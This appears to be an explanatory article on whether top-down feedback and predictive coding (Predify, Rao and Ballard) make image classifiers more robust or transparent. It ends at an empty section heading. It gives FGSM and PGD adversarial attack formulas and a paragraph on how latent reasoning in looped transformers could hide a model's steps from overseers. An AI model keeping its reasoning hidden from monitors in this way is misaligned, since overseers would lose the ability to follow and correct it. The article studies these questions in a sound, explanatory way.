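# Does top-down feedback make neural networks more robust or more transparent?

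## What counts as top-down feedback, robustness and transparency

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. Training adjusts the weights. Most image classifiers are feedforward networks, in which signals pass once from input to output with no loops. Their early layers respond to edges and textures, and their later layers respond to whole objects. Other networks also have top-down feedback connections, which carry a later layer's activity back to an earlier layer while the network is still processing the same input. If the later layers respond as they would to a dog, that activity can change how an early layer responds to an ambiguous patch of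 fur.

Many researchers expect feedback to make networks more robust, meaning harder to fool and more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. Some also expect it to make networks more transparent, meaning easier for people to understand. Both expectations come largely from analogies with the brain.

### Why the brain suggests a yes

The visual cortex of primates has many feedback connections, which a purely feedforward artificial network leaves out. Markov, Vezoli and colleagues (2013), in *Anatomy of hierarchy*, injected macaque monkeys with dyes that travel backwards along nerve fibres, then counted the labelled neurons in each area. Among 339 pathways in the visual cortex, they found twice as many feedback pathways as feedforward ones. The feedforward pathways were stronger on average, so the total number of neurons was about equal in the two directions.

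People also cope well with damaged images. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known feedforward networks on photographs degraded in twelve ways. People and networks did about equally well on changes of colour. People did better on everything else, by a small margin for low contrast and a large one for noise, blur and rotation. But the experiment is hard to use as evidence for feedback, because people did better even though the experimenters used backward masking to minimise feedback in the brain. They showed each image for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patch of visual noise.

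The gap between people and models has since mostly closed. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six artificial distortions, such as images rebuilt from bent vertical strips or covered in stickers. The best models matched or beat the best human observer on most of the distortions, although people still beat every model on the most severe version of the vertical strips. Many of the strong models were feedforward designs, such as vision transformers, trained on enormous collections of web images. They made different mistakes from people, which suggests that they reached the same accuracy in a different way. So human performance no longer shows that feedforward networks lack something they need for robustness. Feedback might still achieve the same robustness with less data or computation.

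Better evidence comes from timing. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) asked people to sort objects into five categories when only fragments were visible. People were right 80% of the time with about 35% of the object showing and 59% of the time with about 10% showing, compared with 20% for guessing. A mask shown soon after the image badly impaired recognition of partial objects but hardly affected recognition of whole ones. Feedforward networks did worse than people whenever less than 40% of the object was visible. An earlier paper, *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (Tang, Buia and colleagues, 2014), reports recordings from electrodes in the brains of epilepsy patients. Signals that distinguished one object from another appeared roughly 100 milliseconds later for partial objects than for whole ones.

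Monkeys show a similar delay on a wider range of pictures. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) selected 266 images that monkeys handled easily but the feedforward network AlexNet did not, along with 149 control images that were about equally hard for both. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway, and measured how long it took before the activity there could be used to identify the object as accurately as the monkey did. The median was 115 milliseconds for the control images and 145 for the difficult ones. The neurons began responding at the same time in both cases, so a later initial response does not explain the 30-millisecond difference.

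None of this shows where the extra processing happens. A signal can arrive late because a higher area sent it down or because neurons within one area kept exchanging signals. Tang and colleagues' 2017 model recovered much of the lost accuracy with connections inside a single late layer and no descending connections. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a 2025 study of human brain recordings, found that recurrent effects begin at 100–120 milliseconds but could not separate the two sources. The cause of masking effects is also disputed. *The role of feedback in visual masking and visual processing* attributes them to feedforward and lateral circuits and finds no strong evidence that feedback is involved.

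The most direct way to test a descending route is to intervene on it. Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, used drugs to silence parts of a frontal area in monkeys while recording from the inferior temporal cortex. The late part of the response, after 150 milliseconds, became less informative, and the monkeys did worse on the images that normally take longest to solve. Their behaviour also became more like that of feedforward models. *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex* reports consistent evidence. Neurons in a mid-level visual area gave a second burst of activity after the frontal area had begun to respond, and that burst distinguished occluded shapes better than the first. Together, these studies are fair evidence that top-down signals help primates with hard images. Whether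 an artificial network gains from the same arrangement depends on what a loop can do that a longer chain of layers cannot.

### Three kinds of connection, and what happens when a loop is unrolled

van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, explain the difference with a network of three areas, which can be written out in a few lines. Call the input x and the activity of the three layers h₁, h₂ and h₃. The feedforward version is

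h₁ = f(W₁x), h₂ = f(W₂h₁), h₃ = f(W₃h₂)

where each W is a table of weights and f is the nonlinear function. Now let the network run for several timesteps on the same input, one timestep being one pass round the loop, and add two more kinds of connection:

h₁(t) = f(W₁x + L₁h₁(t−1) + B₁h₂(t−1))

h₂(t) = f(W₂h₁(t) + L₂h₂(t−1) + B₂h₃(t−1))

h₃(t) = f(W₃h₂(t) + L₃h₃(t−1))

The L weights provide lateral recurrence, carrying a layer's activity back into the same layer at the next timestep. The B weights are the top-down connections, which carry activity from a layer to the one below. At the first timestep there is no earlier activity to return, so the network behaves exactly like the feedforward one until the second timestep.

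If the network runs for three timesteps before its output is read, it can be "unrolled" into a feedforward network that computes exactly the same thing. Each timestep gets its own copy of all three layers, making nine in total, and every connection runs forwards. The top-down connection from h₂ to h₁, for example, becomes a connection from the first copy of h₂ to the second copy of h₁. The unrolled network is deeper, with seven layers on its longest route from input to output, compared with three in the original feedforward version. It has nineteen sets of connections but only eight distinct sets of weights, because the same weights are reused at each timestep.

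Any loop that runs for a fixed number of timesteps is therefore equivalent to a deeper feedforward network with repeated weights, so some feedforward network can compute anything the loop can. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that a feedforward network is also just a looped one with its L and B weights set to zero. They argue for loops on practical grounds. An unrolled network may be too deep to build or to fit inside a skull, whereas the looped version reuses the same hardware. The looped version has fewer weights to store, and perhaps to learn from limited data, and it can run for more timesteps on a difficult image. They describe a looped model that stopped once its confidence reached a threshold. Adjusting that threshold let the model match the accuracy of three different feedforward networks with about the same average amount of computation.

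Repeated weights also restrict a network, and they help only if the same operation is worth applying again, as it sometimes seems to be. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte cite an experiment by Liao and Poggio on residual networks, which are very deep feedforward classifiers with connections that skip over layers. Forcing these networks to repeat their weights, which made them equivalent to loops, left their accuracy on standard benchmarks about the same. Similarly, Kar and colleagues found that very deep feedforward networks and shallower recurrent ones both predicted the monkeys' late brain responses better than AlexNet did.

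We should therefore ask what feedback makes easier to learn or possible to run with less computation. A fair test needs a feedforward network of comparable size and depth, because adding loops to a network usually gives it more weights and more effective depth. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) tested fifteen networks, some feedforward and some with lateral connections, top-down connections or both, on objects hidden by clutter, occlusion and similar damage. In people, masking reduced accuracy on the hard versions and had no significant effect on the easy ones, which suggests that the hard images required recurrent processing. Among the networks, accuracy rose with the number of weights (a correlation of 0.69), and loops made no significant difference once the analysis took size into account. Fifteen networks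 are too few to rule out a small benefit, but the result is a reason not to compare a looped network only with its smaller feedforward parent.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Feedback counts as top-down if activity returns from a later layer to an earlier one while the input stays the same. Several systems that people describe as top-down, looped or backward-running meet only one of these two conditions, or neither.

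A looped transformer is a language model that applies the same block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back to its start. This counts as top-down feedback because the last layer of the block influences the first while the model is still processing the same text. It is simpler than the feedback in the three-layer example, where separate learned B weights determine what is sent down and the descending signal is combined with new input from below. The simplest looped transformer has no such weights, and the block's output just becomes its next input. Someone who drew the whole block as a single layer could fairly call the loop lateral. The label depends on where one draws layer boundaries, which is a good reason not to apply a result from a looped language model to a vision network with dedicated descending connections, or the reverse.

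An ordinary chatbot also has a kind of loop. It produces a token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text and processes the longer text to produce the next one. Information from the last layer does get back to the first, but only as new input, and only a little at a time. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while a layer's activity consists of thousands of numbers. Under the definition used here, this loop is not top-down feedback. The distinction matters for transparency because people can read the tokens.

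A network can also be called top-down without having any feedback. *Top-Down Networks* (Lelekas, Tomen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that begin with a small, blurred copy of the picture and add finer detail in later layers. The idea comes from human vision, which tends to register the gist of a scene before its details. These networks are feedforward because no information flows back from later layers to earlier ones. They resisted many attacks better than conventional versions of the same designs, probably because blurring removes fine-grained noise, but they showed no such gain against attacks that shift or rotate the image. These results are evidence about blurring and the order of processing, not about feedback.

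Backpropagation, the standard training method, does not count as top-down feedback here, although it does run backwards. It works back from the error at the output through the layers to calculate how each weight contributed, so that the training program can adjust it. These signals change the network's weights but not its activity, and they are absent when the trained network classifies a photograph. Nearly every modern network learns by backpropagation, so counting it as feedback would make the term useless for telling networks apart.

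### Robust against what?

A network can be robust in one respect and fragile in another, and papers on feedback measure at least three different things.

Corruption robustness is accuracy under noise, blur, fog and other damage not designed to fool the model. The usual test for image classifiers is ImageNet-C, which applies such corruptions to standard photographs at five levels of severity.

Out-of-distribution robustness is accuracy on inputs from conditions that differ from the training data, so whether an image qualifies depends on what the model was trained on. ImageNet-C tested both kinds of robustness at once when researchers trained models only on clean photographs. Li and colleagues argue that it no longer does so for models trained on web images, because many of those images are blurred or badly compressed. They deliberately made their six distortions strange, and the resulting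 images were further from a large web dataset than ImageNet-C was (about 70 against about 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections).

Training a network on a distortion can greatly improve its accuracy on that distortion. When Li and colleagues gave one large model further training on their own distortions, its accuracy on images covered with stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. But such gains can be narrow. Geirhos and colleagues found that a network trained on images with scattered black and white pixels did very well on that noise but dropped to chance on a different noise that looks much the same to people. Comparing a feedback network with a feedforward one therefore shows little about the effect of feedback unless both were trained on the same images.

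Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that someone has altered to cause a mistake. The attacker can change an input only up to a limit, written ε. Under the most common rule, no pixel value may change by more than ε. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 8 permits changes that are hard to see. Without a limit the attack would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat. An altered input that stays within the limit and causes a mistake is called an adversarial example.

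The simplest attack takes one step. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples (2014)* introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, a number that is large when the model with weights θ gives the wrong answer for image x with true label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would increase or reduce the loss. Backpropagation computes this gradient with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. FGSM uses only the gradient's sign and moves each pixel value by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

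Such small changes work because there are so many of them. If the model's score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the attack would shift it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that sum has 150,528 terms. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that real networks are close enough to linear for this reasoning to hold.

A one-step attack can go wrong because it measures the slope at the original image and follows it in a straight line to the edge of the permitted region, even if the slope changes on the way. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks (2018)* notes that a larger ε generally makes the attack succeed more often but also makes the change more visible. However, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision (2018)* reports early tests on ImageNet in which the error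 rate under FGSM changed little, staying between about 63% and 69% as ε ranged from 2 to 32.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses that room better by taking many small steps:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₖ, y)))

The attacker recalculates the gradient at each new image xₖ and moves every value by a small amount α. The operation Π then brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. With an ε of 8 and an α of 2, the attack can change direction many times within the same limit that FGSM reaches in one step. Attackers often repeat the attack from several random starting points and keep the result that is worst for the model.

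Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε. It is an upper limit on the model's true robustness at that ε, since a better attack may find mistakes that this one missed. Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are a poor guide for finding those mistakes, which makes the model look more robust than it is. High accuracy under FGSM is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. High accuracy under PGD is stronger evidence, but it can still overstate robustness.

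### Transparent in what sense?

"Transparent" has at least as many meanings as "robust". In the weakest sense, a network is transparent if an observer can decode its internal state. The usual method is to train a simple classifier, often a linear one, to predict some property from a layer's activity. Kar and colleagues did this with the brain when they decoded an object's identity from the inferior temporal cortex in 10-millisecond windows. An observer can similarly decode a network with feedback at every timestep and watch its answer change. But decoding cannot establish that the network uses the information. For example, a classifier may be able to decode the background colour from a layer even if later layers don't use it.

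A faithful explanation has to meet a higher standard, which is to identify what actually caused the decision. Researchers can test this by changing or removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the decision changes. Kar and DiCarlo ran this kind of test when they silenced the frontal area instead of only recording from it. Many explanations of image classifiers are never tested this way. Lelekas and colleagues, for example, present heat maps that mark the regions most relevant to a decision, and report that the maps from their coarse-to-fine networks fit more closely around the object. A closer fit helps if the aim is to locate objects, but it doesn't necessarily make a map more faithful. If the classifier relied on the grass behind a cow, a faithful map would highlight the grass.

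The third sense of transparency matters most for language models. It means that an overseer, either a person or a monitoring program, can follow the model's reasoning and perhaps object before the system acts on its answer. A chatbot that writes out its steps gives the overseer something to read, though the text may be unfaithful if something else caused the answer. A looped transformer can carry intermediate steps in its vectors without ever putting them into words, which researchers call latent reasoning. An observer might decode a partial result from those vectors, such as the running total in a sum, and still be unable to follow the whole argument. The same loop could therefore make a model more transparent to a researcher with access to its layers and less transparent to someone who can only read what it writes.

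## Predictive coding: how a higher layer corrects a lower one

Predictive coding, a theory from neuroscience, is one proposal for what signal a network's top-down connections should carry. Each layer predicts the activity in the layer below. The difference between the predicted and actual activity, called the prediction error, then changes the network's activity until the two agree as closely as possible. If the network has learned what ordinary photographs look like, its predictions should leave out noise and tampering, which is why researchers hope predictive coding will make classifiers more robust.

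### Rao and Ballard's model

Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published the best-known version in 1999, as a model of the visual cortex. They assumed that an image x results from a set of hidden causes, such as edges in particular places, with strengths r. A table of weights U holds one pattern of pixels for each cause. The predicted image, Ur, is the sum of these patterns, each multiplied by the strength of its cause. A higher level uses its own causes to predict r in the same way, producing the top-down prediction r_td. The full model can also apply a nonlinear function to each prediction.

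The activity r therefore has to fit the image below and the prediction from above. Rao and Ballard measured how badly it fits both with a single quantity:

E = (1/σ²)‖x − Ur‖² + (1/σ_td²)‖r − r_td‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences. The variances σ² and σ_td² express how noisy the image and the top-down prediction are, and the noisier one counts for less. In the main simulation σ_td² was ten times σ², so a mismatch with the image counted ten times as much as an equal mismatch with the top-down prediction. The complete formula also has terms that discourage large activities and large weights.

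The network reduces E by following its gradient, changing r a little at a time in the direction in which E falls fastest:

change in r = (k/σ²)Uᵀ(x − Ur) + (k/σ_td²)(r_td − r)

Here k sets the step size. The term with x − Ur compares whatever the prediction missed in the image with each cause's pattern, and strengthens the causes that match. The term with r_td − r pulls the activity towards what the level above predicts. The image itself never changes. Over many images, the model learns its patterns by using the same errors to adjust the weights U more slowly.

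Rao and Ballard trained the model on patches from five photographs and compared it with real neurons. Some neurons in the visual cortex respond to a short bar but stop responding when the bar extends further. Of the 32 model units that carried prediction errors, 28 did the same, but only five still did with the feedback disabled. In photographs a short bar is usually part of a longer line, so the higher level predicts the middle of a long bar well and leaves little error. This result supports the model as an account of the brain but is not direct evidence about robustness.

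Either top-down feedback or lateral recurrence can carry out part of the calculation in their equations. Multiplying out Uᵀ(x − Ur) gives Uᵀx − UᵀUr. In this second form, the units within one layer inhibit each other through the weights UᵀU, which is lateral recurrence, and no prediction travels down to the image layer. Only the pull towards r_td still needs a signal from a higher level. A network could therefore benefit from part of this calculation without any descending connections.

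### The Predify update rule

Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, adapted predictive coding so that it could be added to existing image classifiers. They divided each of two trained feedforward networks, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, into blocks of layers and gave each block feedback weights that reconstruct the activity of the block below. They left the original weights unchanged and trained the feedback weights on clean photographs, solely to reconstruct that activity.

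Write eₙ for the activity of block n, with e₀ as the image, and dₙ for the prediction of eₙ that comes down from block n+1. The network starts with an ordinary forward pass, called timestep 0. At every later timestep each block follows the rule

eₙ(t+1) = βₙWₙeₙ₋₁(t+1) + λₙdₙ(t) + (1 − βₙ − λₙ)eₙ(t) − αₙ∇εₙ₋₁(t)

The term with β is the feedforward drive, which is what the original classifier would compute from the block below. The term with λ is the feedback, which mixes in the prediction from the block above. The term with 1 − β − λ is memory, which keeps part of the block's previous activity so that the network changes gradually.

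The term with α is the error correction. It uses εₙ₋₁, the mean squared difference between the activity of the block below and the current block's prediction of it. The gradient ∇εₙ₋₁ measures how that error changes with each number in eₙ, and subtracting it moves eₙ towards values that predict the lower block better. Averaging the error over a large block makes this gradient very small, so Choksi and colleagues scale it up before applying α.

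*Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours in a recurrent neural network* (Pang, O'May and colleagues, 2021) uses the same rule and regroups its terms to show how it derives from Rao and Ballard's 1999 model. Part of the memory term combines with the feedback to give λ(dₙ − eₙ), which is Rao and Ballard's pull towards the top-down prediction. The α term corresponds to Rao and Ballard's correction from below. The feedforward drive, weighted by β, is new, and setting β to zero recovers the 1999 model. Choksi and colleagues kept the drive because it made training more stable.

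It also keeps the network close to its original answer. Suppose the neighbouring blocks hold still, and call the feedforward drive F. The block stops changing when

eₙ = (βF + λdₙ − α∇εₙ₋₁) / (β + λ)

Top-down signals in these networks modify the feedforward output rather than replace it. With the initial settings of β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the block settles at eight-ninths of the feedforward value plus one-ninth of the top-down prediction, adjusted by the error correction. When Choksi and colleagues later tuned the settings of EfficientNetB0 on noisy images, λ ranged from 0.01 to 0.25 in the blocks that receive feedback.

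A network can have the right connections for predictive coding and still not do it. Choksi and colleagues reran an earlier network with a similar design, whose makers had trained all its weights for classification alone, without rewarding good predictions along the way. Its total reconstruction error grew over the timesteps instead of shrinking.

### A two-pixel example

A very small model shows what the loop can and cannot correct. Suppose that an image has two pixels and the model has a single cause e, the brightness of a surface that covers both. The model predicts (e, e), and the clean image is (1, 1). Take the error to be

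E = ½(x₁ − e)² + ½(x₂ − e)²

Its gradient with respect to e is 2e − x₁ − x₂. With a step of 0.25, each timestep computes

e ← e + 0.25(x₁ + x₂ − 2e)

Now suppose that an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.4 and submits (1.4, 0.6). Starting from e = 0.5, the first step adds 0.25 × (2 − 1), which raises e to 0.75. The next two steps raise it to 0.875 and 0.9375, and each further step halves the remaining distance to 1. The reconstruction approaches the clean image, (1, 1), even though the model never received it, because no value of e can make one pixel brighter than the other. The attacker's change remains as a prediction error of (0.4, −0.4).

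If the attacker submits (1.4, 1.4) instead, e heads for 1.4.

| Timestep | e for (1.4, 0.6) | e for (1.4, 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1.175 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 1.2875 |
| Limit | 1 | 1.4 |

Each pixel has changed by 0.4 in both cases, but the model can explain (1.4, 1.4) perfectly as a brighter surface, so the whole change remains and no prediction error reveals it. A classifier that labeled an image "bright" when e exceeded 1.2 would give that label to (1.4, 1.4) but not to (1.4, 0.6). The model partly removes most changes. For example, (1.4, 1) gives e = 1.2, so half of the change to the first pixel appears in the prediction for each pixel.

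A feedforward layer can produce the same results without the loop. If it averages the two pixels, it gives e = 1 for (1.4, 0.6) and e = 1.4 for (1.4, 1.4), as the loop does. If Predify's feedforward drive computed this average, e would start at 1 for the first input, where the gradient is zero, and stay there. In larger models, if the predictions are weighted sums, nothing else constrains the activity, and the causes have distinct patterns, the loop ends at (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀx, which a single feedforward layer can also compute.

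Iteration matters more when the best explanation depends on competition between causes. Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities of the early visual system*, built a two-level model that penalizes active causes, so it has to explain each image with only a few. No single table of weights gives the answer for every image, because whether one cause should be active depends on which others are. The model's feedback strength is adjustable, and they report that feedback helped it reconstruct images from noisy input. Unrolling a fixed number of iterations would still give a feedforward network.

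### From prediction to robustness in four premises

The argument that predictive coding should make a classifier robust depends on four premises:

1. Natural inputs lie near the set of inputs that the model can generate.
2. Perturbations push an input away from that set.
3. The iterations return to the right point in the set, and not merely to a plausible one.
4. An attacker cannot exploit the iterations.

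None of the premises in this list requires feedback inside the classifier. A defence that used a separate generative model (one that has learned to produce realistic images) to clean each image before passing it to an ordinary feedforward network would rely on the same premises. Tests of such defences therefore also bear on the argument for predictive coding.

### What the model can generate

A model that can generate every image trivially satisfies the premise that natural inputs lie near what it can generate. If the two-pixel model had a separate cause for each pixel, it would reconstruct any image perfectly, including any tampering. The premise is useful only if the set of images the model can generate is narrow, with natural images near it and most other images far away.

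The set of images that an ordinary classifier confidently assigns to a class has far more dimensions than the set of real photographs of that class. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise in small colour images with 3,072 pixel values, and adjusted the pixels until a network assigned the image to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and measured the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For a standard network, one measure gave about 3,060 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Another gave at least 500, compared with about 20. A set that extends in nearly all the available dimensions passes close to every possible image, so a small change is enough to move a picture of a dog into the set for "cat".

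These networks had no generative feedback, so the figures do not show what a predictive-coding network can generate. But Predify begins with a forward pass through a classifier of this kind, so its first high-level response can be wrong for the same reason. Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 networks and found that those with lower-dimensional sets tended to have higher robust accuracy. This fits the hope behind predictive coding, if the feedback does narrow the set. Even the most robust network's set was still far wider than the set of photographs.

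Random noise mostly pushes an input away from the set, as in the example of (1.4, 0.6). If the set were a flat surface with 20 dimensions in a space of 3,072, on average less than 1% of the noise's squared size would lie along the surface, and the model could in principle remove the rest. An attacker can look for a perturbation that moves the input along the set instead, as in the example of (1.4, 1.4).

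Defense-GAN cleaned images with a generative model before classifying them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how a later method broke this defense by searching the images that a generative model can produce for the ones that caused the worst mistakes. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found a similar limit in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They found that cleaning an image this way shrank changes that moved it away from the set of natural images, but largely preserved changes within that set.

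Defenders of predictive coding can reply that a change along the set may not be an attack. An image of (1.4, 1.4) shows a brighter surface, and "bright" may be the correct label. If the model's set matched what people recognise, people could also see any change that stayed within it and altered the label. This is a good reply for an ideal model, but for actual networks it assumes a close match between the model's set and human perception, and Salvatore and colleagues found a very large mismatch in the classifiers they tested.

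### Plausible but wrong reconstructions

Reducing prediction error leads to an explanation that fits the input, but it may not be the true one. Pang and colleagues showed this with a visual illusion. When four Pac-Man-shaped discs face inwards at the corners of an empty region, most people see a square that is not there. The researchers trained a small predictive-coding network to reconstruct natural images, then to tell real squares from randomly turned discs. It classified the illusion as a square more often than feedforward versions did, and the brightness of its reconstructions also traced the missing shape. The effect required both the feedback and the training on natural images.

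People make the same mistake, and filling in a missing edge usually helps when something hides part of an object. But the network had replaced an accurate account of the image with a more typical one, which is what an attacker would want.

Predify's iterations slightly improve reconstruction of images with ordinary noise. Choksi and colleagues added strong noise to photographs and measured the mean squared difference between the clean image and the network's reconstruction. Over fifteen timesteps, this error fell from 0.898 to 0.842 for VGG16 and from 0.486 to 0.482 for EfficientNetB0. On images without noise, the same networks reached 0.220 and 0.184. The iterations therefore closed less than a tenth of the gap between noisy and noise-free images in VGG16, and about a hundredth in EfficientNetB0. Accuracy tests are needed to show how much this helps classification.

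A system may not need to recover the clean image to make a classifier more robust. Liu and Wei measured how far attacked images were from their originals before and after three kinds of diffusion model cleaned them. Cleaning increased the distance from about 1.1 to between 2.8 and 3.6, yet it made the classifier somewhat more robust. They attribute this to compression. When the model's internal randomness was held fixed, cleaning shrank a cluster of slightly different versions of an image to about a quarter of its original radius. The clean and attacked versions ended up close to each other, though some distance from where either started, so they were more likely to receive the same label.

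This suggests a weaker form of the third premise, in which the iterations only have to bring the clean and attacked versions together at a point the classifier labels correctly. However, (1.4, 1.4) still violates this weaker form.

### A wrong guess at the top

We can now extend the two-pixel model with a higher layer that predicts a value p for e, adding (e − p)² to the error. The loop then settles with e halfway between the average pixel and p. If the attacker submits (1.4, 1.4) and the higher layer correctly predicts 1, e settles at 1.2 instead of 1.4. Feedback removes half of a change that the lower loop could not reduce. This is the best case for top-down signals, since knowledge of the whole object corrects a detail that looked fine on its own.

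The same pull does harm when the guess is wrong. With the clean image (1, 1) and a prediction of p = 2, e settles at 1.5. If the higher layer can adjust p freely, its own error corrects p, and both values eventually reach 1. But suppose the higher layer can represent only two categories, one that predicts 1 and one that predicts 2. At e = 1.5 both fit equally well, and with any stronger feedback the wrong category would fit better. If an attacker flipped the first high-level guess, the feedback loop could then preserve the mistake.

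*A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference* (Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues, 2021) describes a closely related problem in people. It models an observer who judges a category from a series of brief, ambiguous images. The observer's current belief feeds back to the sensory level and influences how it represents the next image. The observer then treats that representation as new evidence, although part of it came from the belief. An exact calculation would subtract the belief's contribution, but the approximate ones subtracted too little, so early evidence got too much weight. The model predicted how this bias should change with the kind of ambiguity in the images, and the biases of human volunteers shifted as predicted.

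In one version of the model, the bias disappeared as the approximation improved, so feedback does not inevitably cause it. But Predify's rule never subtracts the belief. Its feedforward drive passes all of a block's activity upwards, including the part that came from above. In Rao and Ballard's design, only the prediction error goes up, which reduces the risk of counting the same evidence twice.

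Experiments with blurred pictures suggest that a wrong early interpretation can also persist in people. In *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020) showed people pictures that became clearer in stages. People who started with a very blurred version took longer to recognise the object than people who did not. Pictures broken into fragments caused no significant delay, perhaps because a blurred picture, unlike a fragmented one, keeps an overall shape that people can misread. In an older study that the paper describes, viewers merged a black puppy with its shadow and guessed a bull, a hog or a grand piano.

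Rohrlich and colleagues attribute the delay to top-down signals, partly because masking removed it when the pictures appeared only briefly. This evidence is indirect because researchers dispute what masking does. The delay also survived gaps of at least 105 seconds, so memory must contribute as well as any loop still processing a single picture. Not everyone accepts the effect. *Perception as hypothesis testing*, an earlier paper, measured accuracy differently and concluded that there was no real evidence of harm from early ambiguous views. The equations give stronger grounds for expecting wrong guesses to persist in artificial networks.

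### An attacker who knows the rule

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend on theoretical grounds. Every operation in Predify's rule has a gradient, so an attacker who has the weights can unroll the timesteps and backpropagate through them to the pixels. This steers the attack toward changes that survive the corrections. In the two-pixel model, the gradient of the final e is the same for both pixels, so following it leads the attacker straight to (1.4, 1.4).

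Iterations can still make an attack fail without removing the weakness. Gradients that pass through many steps may become tiny or erratic, and random steps make them vary from one run to the next. Liu and Wei found that a classifier protected by a diffusion model kept 71.9% robust accuracy under a standard attack, but only 23.7% when the attacker could use the same random numbers as the defence. Predify's updates involve no randomness, so they cannot mask gradients in this way, though its loop could still distort them in other ways.

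## Predictive-coding networks tested on noisy, corrupted and attacked images

*Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) notes that most networks inspired by predictive coding are small or specialised, partly because they are hard to train. Predify avoids much of this difficulty by starting from classifiers that already work on full-sized photographs. It keeps the classifier's original weights frozen, so its answers at timestep 0 are identical to the classifier's. These answers serve as a baseline, and any later change in accuracy comes from the loop.

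Comparing a network with a separately trained baseline can mislead. The earlier predictive-coding network that Choksi and colleagues reran had been reported to classify small photographs into a hundred categories with about 60% accuracy without the loop and more than 70% with it. Minor changes to the training schedule raised the feedforward version to 70%. Adding normalisation layers, which keep activity on a standard scale, raised it to an average of 72%, level with the looped network. The same layers did not improve the looped network as much.

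### Accuracy under random noise

The simplest test uses Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Choksi and colleagues added it to the ImageNet validation images and measured accuracy before the loop began and after 15 timesteps. Every block used Predify's default settings.

| Noise (σ) | VGG16, timestep 0 | VGG16, timestep 15 | EfficientNetB0, timestep 0 | EfficientNetB0, timestep 15 |
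|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.50 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1.00 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

The loop helped both networks when the noise was heavy, but it recovered only a small part of the accuracy they had lost. At σ = 1, it restored about 11% of the accuracy EfficientNetB0 had lost to noise, and about 2% for VGG16. It also lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy by almost two percentage points on clean photographs and by 1.4 points at σ = 0.5. Noise at that level had already reduced the network's accuracy from 77% to 58%, so the loop can lower accuracy even on badly damaged images.

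Better pixel reconstruction does not explain these gains. The loop improved VGG16's reconstructions more than EfficientNetB0's, but EfficientNetB0 gained more than four times as many points of accuracy at σ = 1. Choksi and colleagues also found that each block's responses to a clean photograph and to its noisy version grew more alike over the timesteps, in every block of both networks. This supports the weaker form of the third premise, that the iterations bring two versions of an image together without necessarily recovering the clean one.

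### Nineteen corruptions

Choksi and colleagues next tested the networks on 19 types of image corruption from ImageNet-C. The benchmark's overall score, the mean corruption error, averages a network's errors across the corruptions after dividing each by the error of a reference network. With the default settings, the feedback loop reduced errors on several corruptions that add random noise to the pixels, such as Gaussian noise, but did not improve the overall score.

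They then tuned the settings to minimise the average classification loss over four timesteps on images with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, using 2,000 images for VGG16 and 4,050 for EfficientNetB0. In VGG16, the tuning reduced the feedforward drive. If the activity of neighbouring blocks stays constant and the error correction is small, the top-down prediction now supplies about a fifth of the settled activity in each of the three lowest blocks, up from a ninth.

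With the tuned settings, feedback improved the overall score of both networks. It also improved the score of a version of EfficientNetB0 that other researchers had already made robust to these corruptions, even though Choksi and colleagues reused settings tuned for the ordinary version. This is reasonable evidence that the benefit extends beyond the noise used for tuning, but it is weaker because the benchmark includes Gaussian noise and several similar corruptions.

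Residual networks, or ResNets, were harder to tune. Feedback always made them more robust to noise when Choksi and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each noise type, but the researchers struggled to find one set of values that worked for every type.

### Letting training set the feedback strength

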